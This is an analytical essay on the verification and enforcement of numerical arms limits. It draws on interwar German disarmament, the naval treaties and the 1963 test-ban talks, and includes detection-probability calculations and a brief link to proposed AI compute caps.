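# Numerical limits on armed forces and computing power: verification, enforcement and erosion

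## What a numerical cap is and what inspectors can prove

Since the First World War, states have repeatedly set numerical limits on armies, fleets and missile forces. Victors forced some of these limits on defeated countries, and rivals negotiated others. The limits have covered numbers of soldiers, missile launchers and nuclear warheads, warship tonnage, missile range in kilometres and kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors checked some limits on the ground, governments used their own satellites and spies to check others, and a few were not checked. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), but no such international limit is in force.

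A capability cap is an agreed numerical upper limit on a stock, a production rate, a performance level or a use. Agreed limits include those a defeated party accepted under duress. A cap on a stock limits how many of a thing a party may hold at one time. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A cap on a production rate limits output over a period. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state make up to 10 kilograms a year of the most dangerous agents, for protective purposes, at one approved plant outside its main small-scale facility. A performance cap limits what each item can do, however many there are. The US-Soviet Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons, and the United Nations limited the range of Iraq's missiles. A cap on a use limits how much of a lawful thing may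 go to one activity. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and its neighbours, a state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three calendar years. A compute threshold, which would limit the calculations in a single AI training run, has the same form.

A ban is a cap of zero, and it is much easier to verify than a higher cap because a single confirmed item proves a breach. If the cap is 700 missiles, a photograph of one missile doesn't prove a breach unless inspectors know how many others exist. A freeze holds each party at the level it had on a certain date, so negotiators don't have to argue about what the limit should be, but they still have to find out what that level was.

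Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that complete bans have had better wartime compliance than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. But they acknowledge a major exception in the US-Soviet nuclear treaties, which worked despite their complicated rules. They attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and limiting construction in peacetime rather than use in war. Their case for simplicity therefore applies less strongly to peacetime ceilings.

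### From the unit of account to the response

Negotiators begin with the unit of account, the thing the cap counts, which is rarely the thing they fear. They fear destructive power but count launchers, because launchers are large enough for satellites to photograph. When an item's contents are hidden, as warheads are under a missile's nose cone, the parties need a counting rule, a treaty convention that assigns a number to the item. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads but had no counting rules, and Brookings' *New START and U.S. National Security* expresses doubt that the two governments even agreed on what they were counting.

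The choice of unit also determines what stays unlimited. Substitution means moving effort from the capped quantity to one the cap does not count. Before 1914 the European powers had banned poison gas delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead, which Lamberth and Scharre call technically allowable. That rule was a ban, but caps have the same weakness. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate committee report on New START, observed that the treaty did not count bombs and air-launched cruise missiles, so Russia could lawfully build as many as it could afford.

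Next the parties exchange baseline declarations, the first inventories, against which inspectors check later changes. This step has caused more trouble than one might expect. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a dispute from 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament. The American negotiator John McCloy at once insisted that inspectors must check the forces each side kept as well as those it gave up. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, replied that Moscow would accept control over disarmament but never over armaments. An inspector can visit a scrapyard to confirm that a hundred tanks were scrapped, but he has to see the army to confirm that no more than five hundred remain.

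Soviet officials called inspection espionage, and SIPRI concedes that they had a point, since the same data that show compliance can help aim missiles. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection in 1955, the United States already had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces but lacked accurate targets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, treat this as a general obstacle, because the openness that reassures one side can expose the other side's weaknesses. The problem directly affects a cap on a stock, because nobody can check the total without seeing what remains.

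Monitoring, the third step, is the collection of facts. The oldest method is national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to watch another without entering its territory. Later treaties added regular data exchanges, notices of movements and on-site inspections. Some agreements also provide for challenge inspections, which one side demands at short notice at a place it chooses. Woolf (2011) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that states would operate the satellites even without a treaty, but inspections depend on one. When a treaty lapses, states are therefore left with the form of monitoring that reveals least about what is inside buildings. Inspections are also limited. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes a visit as a snapshot of one place at one time, on terms the host has accepted.

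Verification is the judgement of those facts against the text of the agreement. In everyday use the word also covers the inspectors' work, which can cause confusion. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a sceptical American paper from the Cold War, complained that officials treated an ability to observe as if it were an ability to detect cheating. Woolf describes the judgement as essentially political, and a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows why. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, correcting for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. In 1987 six agencies with the same seismic records split three against three on whether Moscow had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. President Reagan broke the tie and charged a "likely" violation. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at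 the Soviet site in 1988 had supported a larger correction. This account comes from *Presidential Report to the Congress* by Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on the question. He thinks the process was political, but he is hardly neutral, because his department was on the side that saw no probable breach.

Agreements differ in who judges compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material on behalf of all its members. The US-Soviet treaties created no independent body to gather data, settle disputes or enforce the terms (UNIDIR, 2019). Each government decided for itself whether the other was complying and took its complaints to a joint commission.

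Enforcement, the last step, means acting on the judgement. Woolf lists options ranging from a quiet query, through a matching build-up, to leaving the treaty. Ifft, writing on the lessons of inspection, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of the system, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

### What a sample of sites can show

Inspectors seldom have the time or the permission to visit everything on a declaration, so they visit a sample. Suppose a state declares N sites, d of which contain a breach, and inspectors choose n at random. The chance that they catch at least one bad site is

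P = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every bad site. With 200 declared sites, 10 of them bad, and 20 inspections, it comes to about 0.34, so the chance of detection is about 66%. A visit to one site in ten thus gives roughly two chances in three of catching a violator who has spread his breach over ten places. If he concentrates it in one place, the chance drops to 10%.

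| Sites inspected, of 200 declared | 1 bad site | 2 bad sites | 10 bad sites | Breach only at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 19% | 66% | 0% |
| 50 | 25% | 44% | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

This calculation slightly overstates the inspectors' chances. It assumes that the host can neither guess which sites they will pick nor clear them in time, and that inspectors always recognise a breach when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 66% falls to about 40%.

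The last column matters more. Hidden capacity means forces, material or chips that a party never declared to the inspectors. When every breach lies outside the declaration, d is zero, the fraction equals one, and inspectors have no chance of detecting a breach however many declared sites they visit. They therefore can't infer anything about undeclared sites from a perfect record at declared ones. Finding undeclared sites requires a separate search, using satellites, informants, trade records and a right to enter suspect places.

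Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had destroyed all 1,846 missiles it had declared by May 1991, with American inspectors verifying the destruction. But no amount of inspection at the declared bases would have revealed another 72 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. These were SS-23s, a type the treaty required Moscow to eliminate. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Washington learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s. Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. The US government still found a probable violation. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany held under a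 similar arrangement.

Nuclear inspectors learned the same lesson on a larger scale. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, though others discovered those weapon programmes, or states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. The agency now also analyses outside information, takes tips from national intelligence services and visits suspect sites, most easily in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which widens its access. Its published conclusions distinguish between a country's declared nuclear material and all its nuclear material. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, reports that during the pandemic years the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use, but for another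 105 it could conclude this only about declared material.

### Detection in time to matter

A 66% chance of being caught may not deter a government. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in Ikle (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters only a violator who expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes Iklé's distinction between restorative measures, which return the military balance to where it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off.

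Suppose a cheater gains G if undetected and is caught with probability p. If the injured side merely restores the balance after detecting a breach, the cheater's expected gain is (1 − p)G, which is positive unless detection is certain. To deter cheating, the injured side must impose a penalty C large enough that pC exceeds (1 − p)G. At 66% detection, a penalty of just over half the gain is enough. But if the cheater thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that anyone will act on the finding, and keeps the gain if nobody does, the penalty must be about three and a half times the gain. Even perfect detection would only reduce that to twice the gain, so more inspectors cannot make up for a weak will to respond. Roberts argues that this problem grows as treaties gain members, because a breach may threaten only a few of them. For example, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring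 North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

American negotiators judged verification partly by whether it left time to respond. In the 1970s they asked whether a treaty was "adequately" verifiable, and the CIA's *SALT II* defined the worst case as a covert build-up followed by sudden deployment in strategically significant numbers. The Reagan administration called for "effective" verification instead. The lasting definition came from its arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, who said the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant move beyond the limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Woolf thinks the two standards were much alike in practice. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

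The standard deliberately tolerates small breaches. Soviet crews broke INF Treaty rules by moving missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times and parking some just outside the boundaries of elimination sites. Hafemeister counts six such violations and judges none militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation took the opposite view of Soviet conduct in general, and cited missile-tracking radar among the serious cases. Hafemeister accepts that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was a clear-cut violation but denies that it could have done much to help shoot down American missiles. The two sides agreed on the facts here but disagreed about how much a small advantage was worth. SIPRI concluded that arguments about verification often stand in for arguments about military doctrine, and that only the test of military significance can support a workable system. That seems right, but what counts as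 significant depends on the height of the cap. Fifty hidden missiles add 5% to a permitted force of 1,000 and 50% to a force of 100. In a 1990s statement that a senator later read into the Congressional Record (2010), Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter made the same argument, that high force levels are a buffer against imperfect intelligence and deep cuts remove it.

How fast detection must be depends on breakout time, which is the time a party needs, after deciding to break a cap, to gain the capability the cap was meant to deny it. Detection, judgement and response together must take less time than that. If a state can break out in six months and its rival needs four to respond, the rival has two months to notice the breach and decide what to do. An annual sample that catches 66% of violators, and 88% over two years if the breach persists, is nearly useless in that case, though it might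 work well against a breakout that takes five years. The IAEA applies similar reasoning to nuclear material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Conversion time is the time needed to turn diverted material into bomb components, on the pessimistic assumption that the necessary plants already exist and the other parts of the weapon are ready.

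When breakout times are short, monitors need to detect preparations to exceed a cap. Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator of New START, framed the question as whether the United States could tell in time that Russia was getting ready to exceed the limits. But some preparations are lawful. New START let both sides store warheads removed from their missiles, which the Senate committee said gave each party a legal alternative to cheating. A party can therefore shorten its breakout time while staying under a cap and passing every inspection.

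### Does inspection hold the cap in place?

The Senate committee also thought Nitze's definition failed to mention that the best verification deters cheating. But nobody can observe a violation that inspection prevented. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which faced few known attempts at serious violation. That record is equally consistent with inspectors deterring cheating and with hardly anyone wanting to cheat. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld took the second view of the Moscow Treaty when he told the Senate in 2002 that it needed no detailed verification, because it only wrote down reductions both governments already intended. Lamberth and Scharre likewise attribute compliance mainly to fear that a rival will answer in kind.

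Inspection might still help states that don't intend to cheat. Visits to Russian bases under the INF Treaty and START, New START's 1991 predecessor, showed that some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate that without such knowledge planners would build too little or too much. A government that overestimates its rival's strength has a reason to leave a cap even if the rival is complying with it.

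Inspection may hold a cap in place, or it may only show whether the parties' interests are doing so. The most useful cases for telling these explanations apart are those in which inspection stopped while the parties' interests stayed much the same, or in which their interests changed while inspectors were still at work.

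## The German army and the great navies, 1919 to 1939

Foreign inspectors left Germany in January 1927, six years before Adolf Hitler came to power. During those years the limits on the German army stayed in force and German governments changed little in outlook, which makes this one of the best cases for seeing what inspection had contributed. In the same period, five naval powers capped their fleets without ever having inspectors.

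### How the victors arrived at 100,000 men

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. It allowed the army 102,000 rifles and carbines, 1,926 machine guns, 252 trench mortars and 288 field guns and howitzers. The navy could have 15,000 men and six old battleships. The treaty banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft and dissolved the General Staff.

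The limit of 100,000 men came out of debates at the peace conference, not from a study of what Germany needed. Burns and Urquidi (1968) trace those debates in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a history written for the US arms control agency. An Allied committee first proposed thirty divisions, with enough rifles for about 330,000 men. A second committee, under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, proposed 200,000 conscripts serving one year each. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, objected that this would give Germany two million trained men in ten years and four million in twenty. He demanded volunteers who would serve at least twelve years.

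The next draft cut the number to 140,000, on the argument that a smaller force of long-serving soldiers would be just as strong as a one-year conscript army, half of which is always still in training. Foch then asked for 100,000, noting that the United States policed a larger population with an army of that size. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, replied that the United States also had its National Guard and state police, which brought the total to at least 300,000 trained men. Foch's figure stood after Georges Clemenceau, the French premier, said France would probably have to face Germany alone and Lloyd George conceded that France should have the decisive voice.

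The rule on long enlistment limited Germany's trained reserve, as Lloyd George wanted. The treaty let the army discharge no more than 5% of its strength early in any year, so at most 5,000 men a year could enter a reserve early, compared with 200,000 a year under Foch's plan. New officers had to serve for 25 years. But Foch had warned that an army's quality depends on its cadres, the permanent officers and sergeants who train everyone else, and that a small long-service army would consist of little but cadres. Burns and Urquidi think both men were presenting political aims as military ones, since Lloyd George had promised voters an end to conscription and Foch wanted to keep it in France. Foch was nonetheless right about the cadres. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, built it into the nucleus for expansion that Foch had described.

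The drafters also saw that Germany might hide soldiers among its officials, a case of substitution. They froze the numbers of customs officers and forest guards at 1913 levels and let the police grow only with the population. According to the notes in the US Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, the Allies allowed 150,000 police in 1920, then fixed the number at 140,000 in 1926, still more than the permitted army, and moved 15,000 forest guards and night watchmen into another category.

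Aircraft caused a similar difficulty because airlines could convert their planes for war. Most of the Allies wanted to keep control of German civil aviation as well. President Woodrow Wilson asked whether they should also limit the building of trains, which could carry guns, and the others gave way.

### The control commissions at work

The treaty put no end date on the main limits, but it gave the inspectors only a few months. France wanted permanent supervision, but the British thought it would breed resentment and the Americans considered it incompatible with German sovereignty. Under the compromise, the Inter-Allied Commissions of Control would supervise only the clauses with a deadline, the last of which fell on 31 March 1920. After that, the Council of the League of Nations could order investigations by majority vote, and Germany promised to cooperate. Germany missed the deadlines,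 and the inspectors stayed for seven years.

The commissions also started late, because the treaty took effect only in January 1920, nearly seven months after it was signed. By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands, and the Germans said they had destroyed others, which nobody could confirm. The Allies did not know how many weapons Germany had owned at the armistice. In 1919 one of their committees concluded that the best course was to ask the German government, and the Allies were still asking in September 1922. The commissions could count the weapons Germany handed over, but without a reliable declaration of the original stock they could not work out how many remained.

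Three commissions covered the army, the navy and the air force. Burns and Urquidi put the army commission's staff at 337 officers and about 700 other ranks, which they think was too few for the work. A review of Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006), a history based on British and French documents, puts its peak at more than 1,200 people from five countries, though the British and French soon dominated as the others lost interest. One of its sections counted troops, another supervised the surrender of weapons and a third dealt with fortifications.

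The commission's officers spent much of their time on definitions. A British general on the commission asked whether war material included field kitchens, lorries, or a steel ingot that somebody might later bore into a gun barrel. His colleague in charge of armaments ruled on the difference between sporting and military rifles, then admitted that factories made both on practically the same machines.

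The commissions had no power of enforcement. The French word *contrôle* means checking or auditing, which describes their work better than the English "control" does. An officer who found a breach reported it to a committee of Allied ambassadors in Paris, which could protest to Berlin.

The inspectors depended on German liaison officers for access. Foch had predicted in January 1919 that inspectors "would only be allowed to see what the Germans wished them to see". Sometimes the liaison officer failed to turn up, which gave the commander of a barracks an excuse to refuse entry. Other officers warned that crowds might attack the inspectors. In 1920 the naval commission accused liaison officers of helping to conceal weapons, and in January 1921 it reported that the destruction of war material had almost stopped. *What arms inspections wrought* (Will, 2002), a sceptical newspaper column written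 as inspectors were returning to Iraq, adds that liaison officers tipped off sites before visits and that 600 gun barrels were found behind false walls in one factory.

The commissions still destroyed a large quantity of arms. Will lists 33,384 cannon, 87,240 machine guns and more than 37 million shells, with 7,000 factories under supervision, but he names no source. The US Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* reprints much higher figures from a speech Hitler gave in March 1935, including 59,897 cannon and heavy-gun barrels, 130,558 machine guns and about six million rifles and carbines. Hitler was justifying rearmament and had good reason to exaggerate how far Germany had disarmed. Even on the lower count, the commissions destroyed more than 100 guns for every field gun the treaty allowed, and about 45 machine guns for every one it allowed.

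In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. The German government responded by refusing any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. The commission managed three visits that year without them, and then the British declined to continue alone. Serious inspection resumed only in September 1924, when the commission made almost 800 visits in six weeks. It found that the army had rebuilt its General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and still held surplus weapons. By June 1925 the Allies had a list of thirteen violations.

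### Labour battalions and the work in Russia

The largest known breach of the limit on manpower came from labour battalions, later called the Black Reichswehr (the Reichswehr was the German army of the time). The treaty obliged Germany to supply workers to destroy its weapons. From 1921 the army used this clause as cover for supposedly civilian units, whose members wore army uniforms, lived in army quarters and received military training. These men did collect illegal arms left over from the war, but they kept the good ones and gave the useless ones to the Allies.

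Within two years the battalions had about 2,000 permanent members and 18,000 on call. By September 1923 estimates ran from 50,000 to 80,000, which would have put Germany 50 to 80% over its cap. The occupation that had stopped inspections eight months earlier also gave the German government a strong reason to want more soldiers, at a time when Lithuania had seized Memel and Poland was pressing for changes to the border. The lack of inspections therefore may not explain the growth. Seeckt, rather than the inspectors, ended the battalions, dissolving them after some of the men attempted a coup at Küstrin in October 1923.

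Other work went on outside Germany, where the commissions had no right to inspect. In March 1922 the army signed a contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in Soviet Russia. German pilots trained at a secret school at Lipetsk from 1924, and in 1926 the two armies agreed on a tank school near Kazan. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague to keep up its knowledge of submarines. Burns and Urquidi suspect that private production abroad was a legal way to get around the treaty, even when the German military paid for it.

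They conclude from captured German documents that the commissions missed many details but no significant violation. They acknowledge that people who break treaties may not leave records of it. The Russian programme is another difficulty, because they also say that the Allies knew nothing of its early stages. Their conclusion holds only if "significant" refers to the strength of the army at the time. The Russian work added little to that strength, but it taught German officers to use the kinds of weapons that the treaty was meant to keep from them.

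### After the inspectors left

In December 1926 the Allies announced that the commissions would leave on 31 January 1927. Five days after the announcement, Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, denounced the army's secret work with the Soviet Union in a speech to the German parliament. The commissions still left on schedule, although a dispute over new fortifications on Germany's eastern border remained open. The Allies settled it the next day by agreeing that Germany would demolish 28 of the fortifications, and individual technical experts confirmed the demolitions by mid-1927.

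From then on the Allies relied on military attachés, informants and whatever the Germans published. The United States similarly had to rely on remote monitoring when it lost inspections under New START. Foch's committee searched newspapers and trade catalogues. It learned from the press that seaplanes had joined naval manoeuvres, and it found a German firm advertising military aircraft to be built in Copenhagen.

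British officers gathered detailed evidence of German violations. General George Milne, the head of the British army, reported in January 1930 that Germany had illegally trained about 7,000 men in 1929, was experimenting with forbidden weapons and had rebuilt at least the core of the General Staff. He also cited secret sources who believed that patriotic associations could supply two million partly trained men. Lloyd George had hoped that banning conscription would keep Germany from training that many, although these men had far less training than a year in the army would have given them. Two years later the attaché in Berlin, Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, described anti-tank guns with real carriages, shields and sights but wooden barrels, which satisfied the treaty. He estimated that a unit supplied with barrels from a secret store could have working guns within hours.

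Burns and Urquidi conclude that attachés and intelligence services did as well as the commissions had. This may overrate the attachés, because they were watching a small army in a country with a free press and a parliamentary opposition, and the commissions had already destroyed the stockpiles.

German plans grew steadily once the inspectors had gone.

| Date | Size of army | What the figure was |
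|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 10 divisions | Treaty limit |
| October 1928 | 16 divisions | Secret programme to equip an emergency army by 1932, for 350 million Reichsmarks |
| Spring 1932 | 21 divisions | Secret programme for 1933 to 1938, for 484 million Reichsmarks, with 150 aircraft |
| March 1935 | 36 divisions | Public law, with conscription |

Weapons lagged far behind. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. In March 1933 its commanders reported that they had only enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. The historian Berenice Carroll, whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, found from the army's mobilisation plans that the general level of rearmament did not rise significantly after the commissions left.

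Inspection and poverty seem to have restrained Germany at different times. Between 1920 and 1922 the commissions supervised the destruction of the wartime arsenal, which had nothing to do with money. After 1927 money mattered more. The army wanted 21 divisions in the 1928 programme but settled for 16 because the country could not afford 21, and then the Depression squeezed the budget again. Inspection had ended by then, so it cannot directly explain why Germany had so few weapons in 1933, but it still had an indirect effect. Even a poor Germany could have equipped 16 divisions cheaply if it had kept its old arsenal. Instead it had to replace what the commissions had destroyed, buying from the few firms that the treaty still allowed to make arms, which used their near-monopoly to dictate prices.

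Carroll also lists political restraints. The limits were part of German law, many Germans approved of disarmament, and governments did not want to damage their foreign policy with flagrant breaches. These restraints disappeared in 1933 along with the financial one. Hitler's government paid for rearmament partly with bills issued through a shell company. By 1938 these bills were worth more than 12 billion Reichsmarks, over thirty times the cost of the 1928 programme. On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force. A week later he brought back conscription and repudiated the limits on the army.

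### Fleets counted by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to a total of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also capped each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each, with guns of no more than 16 inches.

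A warship's weight, or displacement, changes with every load of coal or shells, so the parties needed a rule for measuring it. They agreed on standard displacement, the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans. It also let a navy give its ships more range with only part of the added weight counting against its cap.

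Governments had to notify each other of the displacement and main dimensions of each new capital ship, but nobody had the right to board the ship and check the figures. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, and parliaments published its cost. None of the five governments could easily have hidden one, but a ship's exact weight was much harder to judge from outside.

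Competition moved into cruisers, the main class of warship below the battleship. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, which was part of what Burns and Urquidi call the "failure to limit auxiliary warships". All five navies began building cruisers of the maximum size, including some that might otherwise have chosen smaller ones. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many light cruisers and the United States wanted fewer heavy ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept the caps.

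The 1930 treaty divided cruisers by the size of their guns and set a separate tonnage limit for each type. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built the Mogami class as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and designed the ships to take 8-inch turrets later. It fitted the larger guns after leaving the treaties. The design had shortened Japan's breakout time while keeping the ships within the limit on calibre.

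Other ships were too heavy. Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed about 11,500 tons instead of the permitted 10,000, and its battleship Littorio more than 40,000 instead of 35,000. Germany had accepted similar limits on individual ships by agreement with Britain, but its cruiser Admiral Hipper weighed about 14,000 tons and its battleship Bismarck nearly 42,000. The Royal Navy had a chance to examine one of the Italian cruisers in 1936, when the Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. Inspectors with a right to board ships could have discovered the excess weight years earlier. Still, individual ships exceeded their limits by about 15 to 40%, and no signatory secretly built a second battle fleet.

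Japan had resented its smaller share from the beginning. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London after the other powers refused it equal limits. The treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began the battleship Yamato, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old maximum. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice, and was the first Japanese battleship that the treaty would have prohibited. The notice period and the time needed to build ships gave the other navies more warning than any inspector in Germany had provided, though they did not know how large the new ship was.

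### Detection without a response

Fred Iklé opened "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) by noting that the debate at the time put "great stress" on how to detect violations (quoted in Roberts). He replied that detection deters only a violator who fears the consequences, a point he had made the year before. In that earlier paper he had also considered two consequences short of military action: world opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically.

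Interwar Germany fits this argument well because the Allies usually knew roughly what was happening, while their readiness to act varied widely. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany met their demands on disarmament and reparations. Germany accepted, and by August Foch's committee could report that the army was down to 100,000 men and that Germany had finished destroying the designated weapons. In January 1925 the Allies responded to the general inspection by refusing to leave the northern Rhineland on schedule. That October Krupp at last began demolishing its great gun works, and the Allies started to withdraw the following month. The diplomacy that produced the Locarno treaties also helped in 1925, so Allied pressure was not the only cause.

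With the Rhineland question settled and Britain impatient to end military control, Germany made little progress in 1926 on correcting its remaining violations, but the Allies left anyway. When Foch's committee kept reporting breaches, the British representative refused to join any protest, arguing that the matter now belonged to the League. The League Council never used its right to investigate.

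The occupation of 1923 shows that punishment can set back enforcement, which a simple calculation of penalties leaves out. The Allies carried out their most severe threat, though over reparations rather than disarmament. As a result, they lost their inspectors for most of two years and gave the German army a reason to recruit. Britain dissociated itself from the operation. The Allies had never agreed on how to interpret the violations. The French took delays as proof of bad faith, while Lloyd George blamed them on chaos in Germany. At a 1920 conference, he had "bad faith" changed to "lack of goodwill" in a joint statement.

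In 1930 Milne listed eight kinds of violation but still thought the German army no threat to the peace of Europe. He was right about the army as it then stood, and this gave the Allies a reasonable case for doing little. But he also saw that its leaders were preparing to expand it greatly at some later date. If the Allies judged each breach by its immediate military value, as they would under the later standard of military significance, they could overlook every one and still face an army that was ready to grow quickly.

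Restoring the balance was easier for the navies. The London treaty of 1930 had an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened it, and the 1936 treaty had similar provisions. When Japan would not say what it was building, Britain, the United States and France raised their limit on battleship size to 45,000 tons in 1938. They already had the yards and the will to respond by building more ships. Britain would have needed a large army on the continent to restore the balance against Germany, but Lloyd George had proposed disarming Germany so that Britain could send its army home.

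In March 1935 Hitler announced Germany's violations himself, so other countries no longer needed to detect them. In April the League Council condemned Germany, with only Denmark abstaining, and Germany replied that the Council had no right to judge it. In June Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35% the size of Britain's, including submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned.

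## Nuclear launchers and warheads, 1963 to 2026

The naval powers of the 1920s managed without inspectors because nobody can build a battleship in secret. A small nuclear explosion deep underground is much easier to hide. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many times a year each could send inspectors into the other's territory to look for hidden tests. Moscow offered three and Washington asked for seven.

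### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers outside the Soviet Union picked up most large underground shocks there, but seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have visited the site of a doubtful shock to look for signs of a test, such as fresh drilling or radioactive gas. The United States wanted about twenty visits a year in 1960. As detection improved, it reduced the number to between eight and ten in 1962, and then to seven.

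Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban in December 1962. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev complained that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and that the Americans had made him look foolish. President John F. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and many senators thought seven inspections were too few.

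Suppose seismometers record twenty unexplained shocks in a year, and four of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick shocks at random, three visits have a 51% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits have an 85% chance. If only one shock is a test, the chances drop to 15% and 35%. The two governments negotiated the number of visits without ever settling how large an area a team could search or how it would work there, so they did not know how useful each visit would be.

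Khrushchev said the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and relied on secrecy to protect them. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since August 1960, and a few trips to the sites of suspected earthquakes would have revealed little more. The espionage objection was therefore weaker than it had been against Eisenhower's 1955 proposal.

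In August 1963 the two governments and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. The treaty does not provide for inspections. Both superpowers moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### What the inspected side has to fear

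Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed a formal theory of this kind of dispute in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that in many rivalries, any monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance would also endanger the inspected side, so the rivals keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

A simplified version of the argument has two conditions. Let m be the amount of monitoring and p(m) the chance that it catches a violation, which rises with m. With a cheater's gain G and penalty C as before, deterrence requires

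p(m) ≥ G / (G + C)

Let E(m) be the harm the inspected government expects from what inspectors learn, for example where its missiles are or how few it has. Let S be what it saves by staying out of an arms race. It accepts monitoring only if

E(m) ≤ S

A deal is possible only if some value of m satisfies both conditions. In the example of four secret tests among twenty shocks, suppose the penalty equals the gain from cheating. The required chance of detection is then 50%, which takes at least three inspections. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, the required chance rises to 80%, which takes at least seven. Two governments that agree on all the seismology could therefore want different numbers of inspections because they expect different consequences for a violator.

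Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. The theory is hard to test, partly because a government that doesn't want an agreement may complain of espionage instead of saying so. But it helps explain the design of the later nuclear treaties, whose negotiators kept looking for ways to make violations easier to detect without exposing much else.

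### Counting launchers from space

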